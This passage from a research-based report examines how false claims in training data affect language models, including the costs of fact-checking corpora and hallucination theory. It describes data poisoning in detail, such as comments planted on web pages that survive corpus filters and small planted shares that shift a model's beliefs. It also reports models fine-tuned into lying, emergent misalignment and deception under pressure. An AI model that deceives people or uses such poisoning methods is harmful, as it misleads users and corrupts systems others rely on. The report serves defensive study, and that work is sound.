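| One paid web search (assumed price), without the model's own costs | 2.5 cents | $7.5 billion |
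| A cheap automatic check (assumed price) | 0.1 cents | $300 million |
| Jev reading 2,000 tokens of evidence, without the search | 0.008 cents | $25 million |

A price of a tenth of a cent is plausible only if the developer searches its own collection of reference works instead of paying for web searches. The number of claims is uncertain too. The Wikipedia passages that GPT-4o split were between 100 and 320 characters long, or perhaps 50 tokens on average, and each produced about nine claims. The web as a whole surely has fewer claims per token, since much of it consists of menus, opinions and chat, but if it had as many as those passages, the $300 million would become $2.7 billion.

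### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer pays the $300 million and deletes everything the checker flags. Suppose also that 3% of the claims are false, and that the checker catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. These percentages are illustrative, but the false-alarm rate is roughly in line with that of CLAIRE, which wrongly flagged 21 of the 700 claims in its random sample, or 3%.

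| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 291 billion | 9 billion |
| Deleted | 14.55 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Left in the corpus | 276.45 billion | 1.8 billion |

The share of false claims falls from 3% to about 0.65%. But two of every three deleted claims are true, because there are so many more true claims for the checker to get wrong.

A checker is most likely to flag a true claim when little evidence supports it or when most sources contradict it, as with the early pages saying that COVID-19 was airborne. Losing 5% of the true claims in this way could do more harm than losing a random 5%, which might matter little because large corpora repeat most things many times.

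The result also depends on what the developer does with a flagged claim. Deleting single sentences leaves gaps in the text. Deleting every page that contains a flagged claim would be far worse. A page of 1,000 tokens would contain 20 claims, so if errors and false alarms were spread evenly, about 78% of pages would be deleted. Rewriting is riskier still. If the program "corrected" every claim it flagged, it would turn 14.55 billion true claims into false ones, raising the false share to about 5.5%.

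Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching every error. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of true claims instead of 5%, only 29% of the deleted claims would be true. Meng and colleagues did this in their error count by telling Gemini to leave out anything uncertain, because false positives are "worse than false negatives". This caution lets more errors through. Assuming that the checker catches 80% of errors is already generous, since even the professional annotators in the Japanese test could not reach a verdict on 29% of the claims.

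Reviewing the flags by hand before deleting anything, as Wikipedia's editors do with CLAIRE, would take more than a million people a full working year, at 6.5 minutes for each of about 22 billion flags.

### Checking only part of the corpus

A developer could spend the same money on a smaller part of the corpus and check it more carefully. How well this works depends largely on how many of the claims in that part are false. The table below uses the same checker as before, with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

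| False claims at the start | False claims afterwards | Share of deleted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 3% | 0.65% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 13% |

If medical claims make up 2% of the total, or 6 billion, checking them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $6 million. With the original $300 million, the developer could spend 5 cents on each claim, enough for two web searches at the assumed price. Medicine also has good reference works, and a program can screen text against a database of known medical relationships. In Saju and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 made fewer errors on health claims (21.9%) than on claims about the economy and environment (37.1%). But if medical claims were false no more often than others, the same checker would still delete two true claims for every false one. The developer would need to spend the extra money on reducing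 false alarms.

Automatic deletion works better on websites that are often wrong. On a site where 30% of claims are false, only 13% of the deleted claims would be true. But 8.3% of the remaining claims would be false, so the developer might do better to drop the site. On a careful source with an error rate of 0.5%, nearly all the deleted claims would be true, so it makes more sense to send flagged claims to human editors, who can correct the original for everyone who uses it.

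**Frequently repeated claims.** The developer could also check a claim once and apply the verdict wherever it appears. Suppose the million most repeated claims appear 10,000 times each on average. Checking them by hand at $7.50 each would cost $7.5 million and cover 10 billion appearances, or about 3% of all the claims in the corpus. These are also the claims a model is most likely to learn, and they would include popular misconceptions, which models checking from memory are unlikely to catch.

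A million is still a lot by the standards of professional fact-checking. Saju and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 400 organisations worldwide publish about 110,000 fact-checks a year, so the list would equal about nine years of their output. (A published fact-check takes more work than a verdict on one simple claim.)

The program would then have to recognise each claim however it was worded. DeVerna and colleagues' search tool put the right PolitiFact article among its top three results for 96% of claims, but its searches used the wording that PolitiFact had recorded. Blogs and forum posts would be harder to match. The program would also have to distinguish a page that makes the claim from one that quotes it in order to refute it. If the human checkers got a verdict wrong, the program would repeat their mistake 10,000 times.

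## How much false text changes what a model says?

No checker will catch every error in a corpus, so it matters which errors a model repeats. Experiments show that models repeat some falsehoods, but not all, about as often as they appear in the training text. The training objective suggests this pattern, since a model trained on pages that name Sydney as Australia's capital one time in ten should say "Sydney" about one time in ten. The experiments also suggest that a false claim's share of the text on its own subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus.

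### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Each model saw one correct and one wrong solution to every problem. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random, unrelated errors. In the other, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule.

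A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Against random errors, the largest of the four models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%. Against the false rules, the largest model gave it 48.8%, and the three smaller models gave it between 43.5% and 46.4%. These figures fall below 50% largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The largest model therefore modestly favoured the correct solution over random errors, but did not favour it over the false rules.

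A plausible reason is that a false rule can be as easy to learn as a true one. Once a model has learned the rule, it can predict the wrong solution to any problem, which lowers its loss as learning the correct method does. It can only memorise random errors one at a time. Krestnikov originally made a stronger claim, that models tend towards whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, but withdrew it. The two experiments behind that claim had compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates this tendency.

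To see why, suppose a model expects half of all solutions to be wrong but can't tell which of *N* possible errors will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*. The correct answer then beats any single wrong one, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov's problems had 12 possible wrong answers on average, so against just one of them the correct answer would hold 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 92%, of the probability. A fairer measure adds up all the wrong answers:

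share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer)).

This measure gives 59.0% for the largest model. Counting only the wrong answer that the training text contained gives 77.6%. The usual pairwise test, which measures how often the model favours the correct answer over that wrong answer, gives 87.4%.

Krestnikov repeated the experiment with models of a different design and up to 3.08 billion parameters, and added a third kind of error. For this error, the wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to a correct product, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem.

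| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | Not tested | 43.7% |

The last row doesn't show that the model came to favour the falsehood, since it may only have become less sure of the correct answer. Between the correct answer and the one wrong answer that the digit picked out, a model with 474 million parameters still gave 65% of the probability to the correct one.

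The pattern has two exceptions. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, though on a second corpus the preference appeared at 12 million. Very small models are hard to measure this way because they spread probability over answers they have never seen. The other exception is a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. The 86-million-parameter model preferred the truth to this rule, giving the correct answer a probability of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this second result.

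Adding more errors also had different effects. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct one 20%, but the largest model gave it 36.1%. When a false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, by contrast, the false answer won 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it won 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here, because there is only one possible wrong answer.)

Most of the errors that Nikkei corrected, such as a wrong state or a missing zero, are scattered, and a model trained on other reports of the same event can partly discount them. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are more like false rules, because people repeat them in the same form, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Mathematics is an unusually tidy subject, but Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan".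 Models trained on an even mix of real and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the real ones.

### Medical myths in open corpora

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, studied falsehoods that nobody had planted. They took twelve disputed or debunked medical claims and searched three open corpora for documents that mention both halves of a claim close together. GPT-4o then labelled up to 100 of these documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The estimates below are for Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

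| Claim | Supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Fluoride in drinking water raises cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy is effective for arthritis | 330 | 66% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% |

The magnet and microchip claims have about the same number of supporting documents. But few documents argue against magnet therapy, while documents rebutting the microchip story outnumber those supporting it by more than 20 to one. None of the three models with open training data denied that magnets help arthritis, but all three denied the microchip story when the researchers asked whether there was any evidence for it. Across the twelve claims, the share of documents that supported a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number did.

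Twelve claims is a small sample, the models are old, and a story as notorious as the microchips may be easier to reject for other reasons. The wording of the question also mattered a good deal. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models denied it in 85% of their answers and supported it in 10%. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"), they denied it in 54% and supported it in 31%.

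If what matters is the share of documents that support a false claim, deleting text can make things worse. Suppose 30 documents support a rumour and 70 refute it. A filter that removes 60 of the refutations because they quote the rumour would raise the supporting share from 30% to 75%. A developer could instead lower the share by giving less weight to certain kinds of site. In Dolma, the supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research.

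### Planted medical misinformation

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the models trained on the false claims, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team is based.

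All the false text concerned one subject, so it made up far more than 0.001% of the text on that subject. If one token in 10,000 were about vaccines (an invented figure), the planted text would be about a tenth of the training text about them. The experiment therefore fits with Jia and colleagues' finding that the share within a subject matters. This concentration may also be why the benchmarks did not detect the damage, since a test that covers all of medicine has few questions about vaccines.

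The team's defence checks a model's answers rather than its training text. It compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, gives the defence's F1 score as 85.7%, which implies that roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

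That error rate would do a lot of damage if a developer used the flags to delete training text, but it matters less when screening answers. A hospital needs to check only the answers that its staff and patients will read, and a false alarm means they have to look at an answer again. However, a knowledge graph can check only the kinds of relationship it contains, and someone has to update it when the evidence changes.

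### How much planted text survives filtering

Alber and colleagues put their false text directly into the training data. Text planted on the open web first has to be collected by a crawler and pass the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach the training data. They took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced the existing comments with planted text, and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma.

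| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The last three filters together stopped about 95% of the pages that reached them, but Graf and colleagues found that the planted text had no significant effect on whether a page passed. The pass rate was 5.5% for pages with planted comments and 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a false comment under a good article usually gets through if the article does.

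Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). This comparison overstates the threat. It holds only if someone has planted text on every page with a comment section. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, about a twentieth of a thousand-token page. But planted text that makes up a tiny share of a corpus can be a large share of its text on one subject.

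Rewriting the pages gives only partial protection. In a separate test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, as expected when a rewriter is faithful to the original.

Graf and colleagues added short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to pretraining text. They then tested how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the promoted company. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

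| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples that didn't mention the planted text removed most of the effect, and what remained may be noise. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 40% of the effect survived at the highest dose of planted text. These results are reassuring about larger models, though a mild preference between two brands may be easier to remove than a belief about a fact.

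Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and flag text added to old pages between crawls. They also suggest that websites require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate repetitive comments. Separating comments from articles would also make source records more useful. If a record holds only the web address, it attributes a stranger's comment to the newspaper that hosts it, and a model that has learned to treat the newspaper as reliable might treat the comment the same way.

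### Overwriting what a model already knows

Developers often update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether false text in such an update can displace facts the model has already learned. They chose 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic prose, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

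| Share of the statements that were false | Answers giving the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's summary puts the rate of false answers above 55% for the even mixture too, but its detailed results put it below a third. The rate is presumably that low because the models had learned the truth beforehand. Krestnikov's models had not, and they showed no preference between the truth and a consistent false rule.

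As the false share grew, the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones, while the proportion of unclear answers stayed between about 25% and 35%. The switch was often abrupt and followed long stretches of training with no visible change. A developer who watches for growing uncertainty would therefore miss the problem. TruthfulQA would probably not reveal it either, since scores on that test hardly changed. Answers about concrete, common facts changed more than answers about specialised ones, which is odd if repetition protects a fact. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they more often gave an unclear reply than the false one they had learned in English.

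The training text contained only statements about the tested facts, so the percentages, like Jia and colleagues' figures, are shares of the text on a subject. In a real update, billions of other tokens would dilute the false statements. Such narrow training also damaged the models more generally. After enough of it, they produced repetitive or fragmented text when asked to justify a false answer. Churina and colleagues restored up to 56.8% of the lost facts by copying internal activity from an undamaged version of the model, but a developer who still has that version could go back to it.

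### From answers to decisions

In the tests so far, models mostly answered questions about the false claim itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined what happens when a model has to use the claim for something else. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. The models then took part in a guessing game in which a simple program has to pick France's capital from eight city cards. Its only clues are the model's answers to seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program always follows the same rule, so only the model's answers can change its choice.

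When tested directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements. But its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and some fitting Berlin, can lead it to choose a third city.

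A model could also pass the direct test and still make bad decisions. With half as many false statements in its training, the smallest model gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. False training had made the two capitals almost equally probable, with the true one slightly ahead.

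Correcting the models afterwards gave mixed results. In one experiment, the models had been trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After further training on true statements, they favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. In another experiment, the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as is more typical of a real corpus, and accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Each experiment consisted of three runs, and the capital game used very high doses of false text, about a third of the training text for the smaller Qwen models. The collapse to chance is therefore probably a poor guide to ordinary training, but it does show that a model's preference for the right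 answer in a direct comparison is weak evidence that the correction worked.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen model on text in which the posts made up less than 2% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. In 15 of 36 answers, the model stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

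Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a checker that searched for the false number would have missed more than half of the 15. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out what the model had learned.

| Number in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
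| 24 | People charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | People charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The arrest story came from the wording alone. This is a problem for fact-checking programs, because "24 people were arrested for arson" has the correct number and differs from the police statement only in a legal distinction. Each row covers only 12 answers, all about one story, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs.

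### The falsehoods that matter most

A falsehood is most likely to reach a model's answers if it is consistent, often repeated and seldom contradicted. Where a government controls the press, its propaganda can be all three. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% did.

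The researchers then continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Human raters also found commercial models' answers more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons, although post-training or ordinary differences of opinion between Chinese and English writers could explain some of that gap. A fact-checking program might find nothing wrong with a flattering answer, since it can flatter without saying anything false.

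Repetition also affects how models treat text in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from social media, but that repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

The number of errors in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. A million pages that each contain a different error may mislead a model less than a few hundred that repeat one unchallenged claim. Developers can look for such claims without reading everything. Jia and colleagues sampled 100 documents for each of twelve claims. Doing the same for a million common claims would mean reading 100 million pages, or less than 1% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. But the sample would show only which claims go unchallenged, and most of those are true. Hardly anyone disputes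 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but in C4, another of the corpora that Jia and colleagues searched, 95% of the documents that take a side on magnet therapy for arthritis support it. To tell whether an unchallenged claim is true, developers need evidence from outside the corpus.

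## Does truer data make a more honest model?

Suppose a developer checked every claim in a corpus against outside evidence and removed every falsehood. A model trained on the result would no longer learn that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would still make false statements, because people would ask it about things the corpus never mentions. It might also mislead people about things it had learned correctly, as the shop chatbot does when it conceals a recall. Truer data could therefore make a model more accurate without making it more honest.

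### Errors from an error-free corpus

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must produce falsehoods even if all their training data is true. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or, to use one of their examples, who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. The product of two numbers isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for multiplying.

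A tiny corpus might state ten birthdays, all correctly: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three private people once each. Three of the ten mentions, or 30%, are of people who appear only once. Statisticians use this share to estimate how often the next mention would be of someone new. (Ten mentions are too few for a good estimate, but the method works well on large collections.) A model that has learned to write text like this corpus will therefore state the birthdays of new people about 30% of the time. It has no information about their dates, so it will get about 364 in 365 of them wrong. Checking the corpus for mistakes would not prevent these errors, because every date in it is already correct.

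*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let *N* be the number of times the corpus answers a question of the relevant kind, *s* the share of those answers that are the corpus's only answer to their question, and *E* the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

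The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. An auditor calculates the share of real answers from the corpus to which the model gives more than a certain probability, does the same for answers the model generated, and takes the difference.

Suppose a corpus states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.2, 2/*E* is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If people ask about each birthday as often as the corpus mentions it, a perfectly calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million mentions and the same *s*, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls below 8%. The formula is therefore informative only for large collections of facts.

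Both proofs assume that the training text is entirely true. This makes the result stronger, since false text could only add errors. They also assume that the corpus contains no hints about the facts it leaves out, which is more restrictive because real corpora often do. A model that has never read about a certain Brazilian footballer can still guess that the player speaks Portuguese. The proofs also don't explain errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent academic references, for example, because most real ones appear in several places. When models invent references anyway, the cause must be something else, such as a limited capacity to store titles.

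The original proof applied only to calibrated models, which left open whether a badly calibrated one could avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it generally can't. Whether a model hallucinates depends on how much probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If it produces such statements at all, it will very probably hallucinate, and more data alone will not prevent this.

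However, Das and Srivastava point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the corpus could produce. If the source were a set of flat-Earth newsletters that never called the Earth round, a model that called it round would be "hallucinating". The theorems are about departures from the source, and they apply to truth only when the source is true.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on facts about films. The training data contained no false statements, and only the frequency of the facts varied. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented films in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. (The formula allows for a figure below 100%, because miscalibration rose too.)

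Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 made-up biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut one small model's hallucination rate by about 40%, although no fact in the data had changed. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start; repetition at the end made them worse. Repetition is therefore an unreliable remedy, but the experiments show that a model's errors depend on how often facts appear as well as on whether they are true.

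This is a problem for developers who clean a corpus by deleting text. If a fact-checking program wrongly deleted 5% of true claims at random, nearly one in ten of the facts mentioned twice in the corpus would be left with one mention. The cleaning would remove some falsehoods that the model could copy, but it would also create some new occasions for the model to guess.

### Replying "I don't know"

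Models do not have to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for predicting ordinary text, the task pretraining rewards. As *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, a system can trivially avoid hallucination by declining every question, so the number of questions it can still answer is what matters.

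In the birthday example, post-training could teach the model to decline to answer whenever its training data didn't include the date. Most of the 18% of wrong answers would then become non-answers, without any change to the corpus. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that declines to answer.

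The paper proposes that each test state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure of an answer, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should say "I don't know". Under ordinary marking, its expected score would be 0.8, so it should answer.

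A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know is being honest as well as avoiding an error. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The model probably didn't represent any of those dates as true or as false, so if it was being dishonest, it was about how much it knew. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if a corpus contained only facts, any falsehood from the model would contradict its training data and so amount to a lie. That definition of a lie is too broad, because it would include guesses like these.

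### Fine-tuning on what a model already believes

One might expect that training on truer examples would at least never make a model less accurate. But it can, according to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). The researchers behind it fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They took the examples either from Wikipedia or from the models' own answers, and split them into single claims. They then filtered the models' own claims in one of two ways:

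- The *document filter* kept a claim if the matching Wikipedia text supported it.
- The *belief filter* kept a claim if a linear classifier, reading the model's internal activity, predicted that it was true.

They joined the surviving claims back into paragraphs, using the same number of claims under each method. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, one of the models. The last three columns give the percentage of claims in its new answers that Wikipedia supported.

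| Fine-tuning text | Supported claims in that text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 100%, by assumption | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Own answers, shortened at random | Not reported | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Own answers, document filter | 100%, by definition | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Own answers, belief filter | 80–86% | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

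The belief filter let through more unsupported claims than the document filter but produced more accurate models. The same was true for the other two models, although the difference for one of them was only 0.1 points. For one model's plot summaries, just 63.5% of the claims in the fine-tuning text had support.

A likely explanation is that examples containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to make claims its earlier training doesn't support, including on other subjects. Consistent with this, the belief filter generally helped most with people and works that rarely appear in a large web corpus. In one severe case, fine-tuning on correct answers lowered Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA, a short-answer quiz, from 68.3% to 44.2%.

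Part of the gain on the longer answers comes from the model saying less. Mistral's biographies shrank from an average of 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and Mistral declined to write 29% of the biographies, up from 1%. The number of supported claims in a typical biography fell from about 19 to about 8. The belief filter also favoured vague statements such as "Raumer published books", which are hard to get wrong. On TriviaQA, where every answer is a single fact, the document filter did slightly better (72.9% against 71.0%).

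The belief filter also depends on outside evidence, because the researchers trained the classifier on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. Some of the "unsupported" claims it kept were probably true, since an article can leave things out.

These results don't count against correcting a pretraining corpus, because the experiment used a small set of examples after pretraining, when a model has already learned most of its facts. At that stage, a true example can do harm if it differs from what the model has learned. The belief filter is closer to training for honesty than for accuracy, because it rewards the model for stating what it already represents as true.

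### Training against likely falsehoods

True text can also produce false answers if it is unbalanced. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus in which the statement that Brand A's shoes are red appears a thousand times as often as the statement that Brand B's are blue. A model trained on it may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Both statements are true, so no fact-checker would change either.

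Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, try to correct the model instead of the text:

1. They ask the model to complete a known fact, such as what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of, and collect its 50 most probable answers. The correct one, Yungay Province, ranked 29th.
2. They pool the wrong answers that the model gives most often to that type of question, and draw five at random from the top 20.
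3. They train the model to prefer the correct answer to each of the five. At the same time, they train it to predict the correct answer in the ordinary way, token by token.

They tested the method on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that had been pretrained but not post-trained.

| Extra training | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
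|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Preferring the truth to likely falsehoods | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Predicting the truth | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% |

Training the models only to prefer the truth to likely falsehoods made them worse, perhaps because it mostly made the falsehoods less probable without making the truth more probable. When combined with ordinary prediction, this training raised scores 8 to 10 points above those from training on the true statements alone.

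But Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same PopQA facts they tested them on, and do not appear to have held any back. The scores therefore measure how well the models memorised the answers, not whether they became more accurate about anything else. Somebody also had to supply the correct answers. Self-improving pretraining avoids this by using a judge model, but a developer applying PretrainRL to a whole corpus would first have to establish what is true.

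### Training a model to give wrong answers

The best evidence on honesty comes from fine-tuning, and the early work is now mainly of historical interest. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, mathematics and programming. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the correct answer and another defending a wrong answer. Cho fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter Meta models on different mixtures of these explanations and tested them on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

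| Share of false answers in fine-tuning | LLaMA 1 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 26.5% | 19.7% |

LLaMA 2 lost only about eight points when three-quarters of its examples were false. When all of them were false, it scored below chance, which is hard without some information about which answer is right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the score of 57.5% means LLaMA 2 knew about 43% of the answers. If it had always avoided the answers it knew were right, it would have scored about 14%. Its actual score with all-false examples was roughly halfway between that and chance.

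Cho concludes that the model learned to lie, citing three replies to easy questions, including one that advised a sick person to visit an engineer. These replies meet a strict definition of dishonesty if the model represented the right answer as true. But every example it had learned from answered a question wrongly, so it may have learned that giving wrong answers was the task. Making a quarter of the answers true was enough to break that pattern, which would explain why the collapse came only when 100% were false. Further training on true answers restored most, but not all, of what LLaMA 2 had lost.

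### Wrong advice and wider misconduct

More recent studies have found that fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer is, roughly, one that is harmful, hostile or otherwise contrary to what people want from an assistant.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it misaligned on general questions too. The subtly wrong answers, which included more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. Removing only the obvious errors from training data would therefore leave the slightly more harmful ones in place.

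*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The original model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time. After researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, but the model also gave them when asked about its view of the world or asked for everyday advice about other people.

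All the advice in those experiments was bad, but smaller shares can also do damage. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into the data for an ordinary fine-tuning task made models behave dishonestly. This paper is also the most direct evidence on honesty, because its tests covered lying under pressure and the models' statements conflicted with what they appeared to believe.

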